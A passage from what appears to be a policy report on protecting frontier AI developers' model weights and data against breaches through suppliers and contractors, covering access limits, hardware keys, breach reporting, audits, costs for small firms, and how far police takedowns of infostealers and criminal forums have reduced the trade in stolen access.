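In such a test, a developer could give the testers more than the employee's login that RAND suggests. Shah and colleagues recommend giving testers of a model's safeguards extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the testers can. The same reasoning applies to network tests, so a developer could give its testers a contractor's login and a map of its systems, then see whether they can reach the weights within a month.

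### What should change for suppliers?

ZeroFox expects that access to suppliers that hold their customers' logins will sell at a premium in 2027. If that is right, brokers will have more reason to look for these suppliers, and small firms won't be able to rely on going unnoticed.

Suppliers can limit what a buyer of stolen access gets. Lojo advises firms that manage technology for several clients to keep each client's logins and systems separate, so that a stolen account opens one client's systems instead of all of them. The firm then has more accounts to manage and may lose some of the savings from using the same tools for every client.

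**Limiting access to what the task requires** works in the same way. A grader who compares two answers from an unreleased model needs to see those answers, but doesn't need to download the whole collection or query the model freely. The developer can show her one pair at a time, cap the number she sees each day, and have her access end automatically when the project does.

The limits should cover documents as well as systems. The information stolen from Mercor helped outsiders find Claude Mythos Preview, so even a description of how a developer names and organises its models can help an intruder.

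**Separate devices** protect against the most ordinary kind of infection. If the bookkeeper in the invented example had used one laptop for work and another for games, the malware in the pirated game would have found no company passwords to steal. The work laptop should also block unapproved software, or the bookkeeper will eventually install the game there too.

Buying laptops at $500 each would cost a firm with 50 employees $25,000. A labelling company with 10,000 people working from home would have to spend $5 million, and many of those workers might stay for only a few weeks. It would be more practical for the company to assume that some of their home computers are infected and to show each worker very little.

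**Reporting breaches quickly** gives customers a chance to cancel their keys before someone uses them. Notion waited a month for Fireworks to tell it that its customers' data might be affected. A contract could require the supplier to warn a customer within 24 hours of reasonably suspecting a breach, and to list which of the customer's keys and data the affected system held. The supplier can prepare most of that list in advance and can send it before knowing what the intruder took.

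Early warnings will often be false alarms, and customers will replace some keys unnecessarily. Harsh penalties for a breach may also make suppliers slower to admit one. A better contract would punish late reporting more severely than the breach itself. The developer should also be able to cut off a supplier's access without the supplier's help, so that a stolen account doesn't stay open over a weekend because nobody answers the phone.

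**Audits** can show whether a supplier keeps its promises. Gekker and colleagues report that experts ranked better methods for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance. But an audit only covers the supplier's security at the time, and an employee's computer can be infected with an infostealer the following week. Rapid7 warns that complying with a policy is not enough unless the company continuously monitors how people use their accounts. Testing a supplier's security with an ordinary employee's login would reveal more than asking the supplier to fill in a questionnaire.

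### Can small contractors afford it?

A serious objection to all this is that a developer may demand security that a small contractor can't provide. If each of the 24 security specialists that RAND's SL3 requires costs $150,000 a year, a labelling firm with 50 employees would have to spend $3.6 million a year, or $72,000 per employee. It would either go out of business or sign the contract without meeting its security requirements.

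The best solution is to give small contractors less access, so that they don't need such strong defences. Graders can work on the developer's own system, each with a hardware key and a locked-down laptop. This equipment costs about $28,000 for 50 people at the prices used above. The contractor then no longer stores the model's answers or any of the developer's access keys. Someone who buys a grader's password can't log in without her hardware key, and even if he takes over her laptop, he sees only what she can see.

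This doesn't work for every supplier. A firm that tests an unreleased model for dangerous abilities has to query it at length, sometimes with the model's safeguards turned off. A cloud provider has to hold the weights, and companies like Braintrust have to hold some of their customers' keys for their products to work. These suppliers need strong security of their own, and a developer may have to choose a larger firm or do the work itself.

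Moving contractors onto the developer's systems puts more outsiders' accounts inside its network. If the developer doesn't keep the contractors' workspace separate from everything else, a grader's stolen account will be more useful to a thief than before. A contractor with five clients may also end up with five sets of laptops and rules, unless the developers agree on a common standard.

Developers should probably pay for most of this. A contractor that spends more on security has to charge more, so it may lose the contract to a careless competitor. The developer chooses between them and has far more to lose from a theft, since the contractor may lose only one client. If the developer paid for the laptops and keys directly, the contractor would not be tempted to save money on them.

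Public money is easier to justify when the attacker is a foreign state or the harm would fall on the public. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked partnerships between governments and AI companies sixth in importance, partly because some protections cost more than a single company can justify commercially. Critics could fairly object that frontier developers are rich enough to protect their own products. The case for public money is therefore stronger for things several companies can use, such as tamper-proof hardware or a common auditing method, than for a developer's routine security.

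Governments could also help companies warn each other. The experts ranked sharing information on incidents and threats second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. If one developer finds that a criminal has sold a testing firm's login, the firm's other clients need to know that day. Companies may hesitate to share a warning that could embarrass them or get them sued, so they need a trusted channel and clear rules about who may see the information.

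### What have police operations achieved?

Police have closed or damaged many of the best-known forums and infostealer networks since the spring of 2025, but most of them, or close substitutes, were operating again within months.

| Target | What the authorities did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Lumma, an infostealer, May 2025 | Took over or blocked about 2,300 web domains | Attacks returned to their usual level in June and July |
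| XSS, July 2025 | Arrested the alleged administrator and seized the forum | The forum reappeared, but users trusted it less |
| BreachForums, during 2025 | Disrupted it repeatedly | DarkForums absorbed many of its users, and revived versions competed with it |
| RAMP, January 2026 | Seized the forum | Its administrator planned no successor but intended to keep buying access |
| StealC, an infostealer, June 2026 | Dismantled servers and domains | Its operators rebuilt the network, and police attacked it again in November |

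Lumma recovered fastest. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* reports that the number of Trend Micro customers' accounts targeted by the malware dipped only slightly in May, and the servers behind Lumma began to recover within weeks. The developer said that police had erased his main server's disks and backups but couldn't seize the machine because it was in a country they couldn't reach. Afterwards, the operators relied less on the American company Cloudflare and more on hosting companies in Russia. The operators also became harder to watch because they moved away from public forums.

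Exposing its alleged members seems to have hurt the infostealer Lumma more than seizing its domains did. When someone later published the identities of the alleged core members, Trend Micro saw a marked decline in Lumma's activity. But many of its customers moved to the rival infostealers Vidar and StealC, and Lumma itself then recovered, so the risk to companies' passwords probably changed little.

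In June 2026, an international operation targeted StealC, SocGholish and Amadey. Russian spies had used Amadey to reach Ukrainian military devices. Albanian Daily News' *Global Cyber Strike Disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC Malware Networks* (2026) reports that police and companies acted against 326 servers and 142 domains, recovered as many as 27 million stolen logins and restricted the use of more than €41 million in cryptocurrency.

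By November, StealC had a new network, and police dismantled more than 100 of its servers. Martin reports no arrests, charges or cryptocurrency seizures this time. German investigators had traced the servers to Virtualine, a "bulletproof" host, which promises criminals that it will ignore complaints. The FBI had seized Virtualine's domain in October. Martin (2026), in *FBI seizes 'bulletproof' hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*, quotes Virtualine's offer to host "all illegal/black hat activities". Targeting such hosts may be more efficient than pursuing each infostealer separately, because one host can serve many criminals, though those criminals can move to another host.

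The operation against XSS went further because police arrested the man they believed ran it. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* dates the seizure to 23 July 2025 and says the investigation reportedly began in 2021. SC Media's *Major Russian-language cybercrime forum XSS.is shut down, alleged admin arrested* (2026) says the forum had more than 50,000 members and the suspect allegedly earned over €7 million as an escrow agent. If he kept 5 per cent of each deal, which is only a guess, he would have handled about €140 million of trade. Strangers may need years to trust a new administrator with that much money, even though a replacement forum can copy the website in a day.

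Even so, XSS was working again by late January 2026. After the FBI seized RAMP, its administrator, "Stallman", used XSS to announce that he would not build a new forum. ZeroFox's *The Underground Economist* (2026) reports that he also said he would keep buying access to large organisations' networks. He had lost his marketplace but still had the contacts he had made there. Other users may have had more to fear, because screenshots of what looked like RAMP's database, including private messages, soon appeared on Telegram.

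BreachForums shows how the trade can spread out. Rapid7 found about 52 per cent fewer access listings there in late 2025 than a year earlier. It thinks the drop was probably due to the disappearance of prominent sellers such as IntelBroker, whom police had arrested. Meanwhile, DarkForums became the busiest forum in Rapid7's study. Rival criminals, like the police, can evidently damage trust in a forum. DarkForums was later breached, and according to ZeroFox, the people running BreachForums published what they said were nearly a million private records of its users.

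### Did the takedowns reduce the trade?

The visible trade in network access has shrunk. *Darknet forums fragment as observed breach activity rises* (Gibson, 2026) describes a study by the security company Check Point, which counted an average of 471 access brokers' posts a week before the XSS seizure and 339 afterwards, a fall of 28 per cent. Check Point could not establish where the missing deals went and considers private trading a possible explanation. Nobody has ruled that out, so the fall doesn't show that the takedowns reduced sales.

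The numbers also depend heavily on what researchers count. Check Point's 471 posts a week would come to more than 6,000 a quarter, about ten times the 620 listings that ZeroFox counted in early 2025. Check Point may have included more forums, repeated advertisements or sellers' replies.

Crimes that depend on access show little sign of declining. Check Point observed an average of 273 breaches and leaks a month before April 2025 and 315 a month from then on. ZeroFox counted about 718 extortion victims a month up to October 2026, 25 per cent more than the 573 a month in 2025. These counts rely partly on criminals' own claims, and they might have risen faster without the takedowns.

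Prices don't suggest a shortage either. If police had made access scarce, its price should have risen, but ZeroFox reports that the average price of the cheaper types fell between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, to less than $500. This is only weak evidence that supply held up, because some of the fall may have come before the takedowns, and demand may have dropped or the best access may have moved to private sales.

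Police operations still help by returning stolen logins to people who can change them, and seized records can identify buyers and sellers. The operations also create distrust among criminals, which makes it harder for a stranger to buy access. This could protect AI suppliers from novices and perhaps from an intelligence officer who wants to browse anonymously, but it does little against buyers with established contacts. But security companies also see fewer listings, so they can warn fewer victims.

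Arresting people and seizing their money probably does more lasting damage than seizing domains, which criminals can replace in weeks. But many of the people involved live in countries that won't arrest them, so developers can't rely on the police to shut down the market.

### Where to start

The evidence favours four measures for a frontier developer:

1. Require hardware keys for every account that can reach internal systems, including suppliers' accounts, and tie sessions to devices wherever the software allows it.
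2. Keep the weights on separate systems, with approval by two people and tight limits on outgoing data.
3. Give suppliers only the access their task needs, through a workspace that the developer controls and can close within minutes.
4. Hire outside testers who start with a supplier's login, and fix whatever lets them get closer to the weights.

The second measure matters most for protecting the weights, because it still works when an attacker uses a stolen login to get past the first. Confidential computing should come next, particularly if the developer fears attack by a state or needs protection from its own cloud provider. Watching criminal forums also helps, but too many sales are now private for a developer to depend on it.

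A small contractor can manage with fewer measures. It should delete client data and access keys it no longer needs, give staff hardware security keys and work laptops that block unapproved software, and agree to warn clients within a day of a suspected break-in. Deleting old material should come first, because it costs almost nothing and limits the damage even if a thief gets past the other protections.
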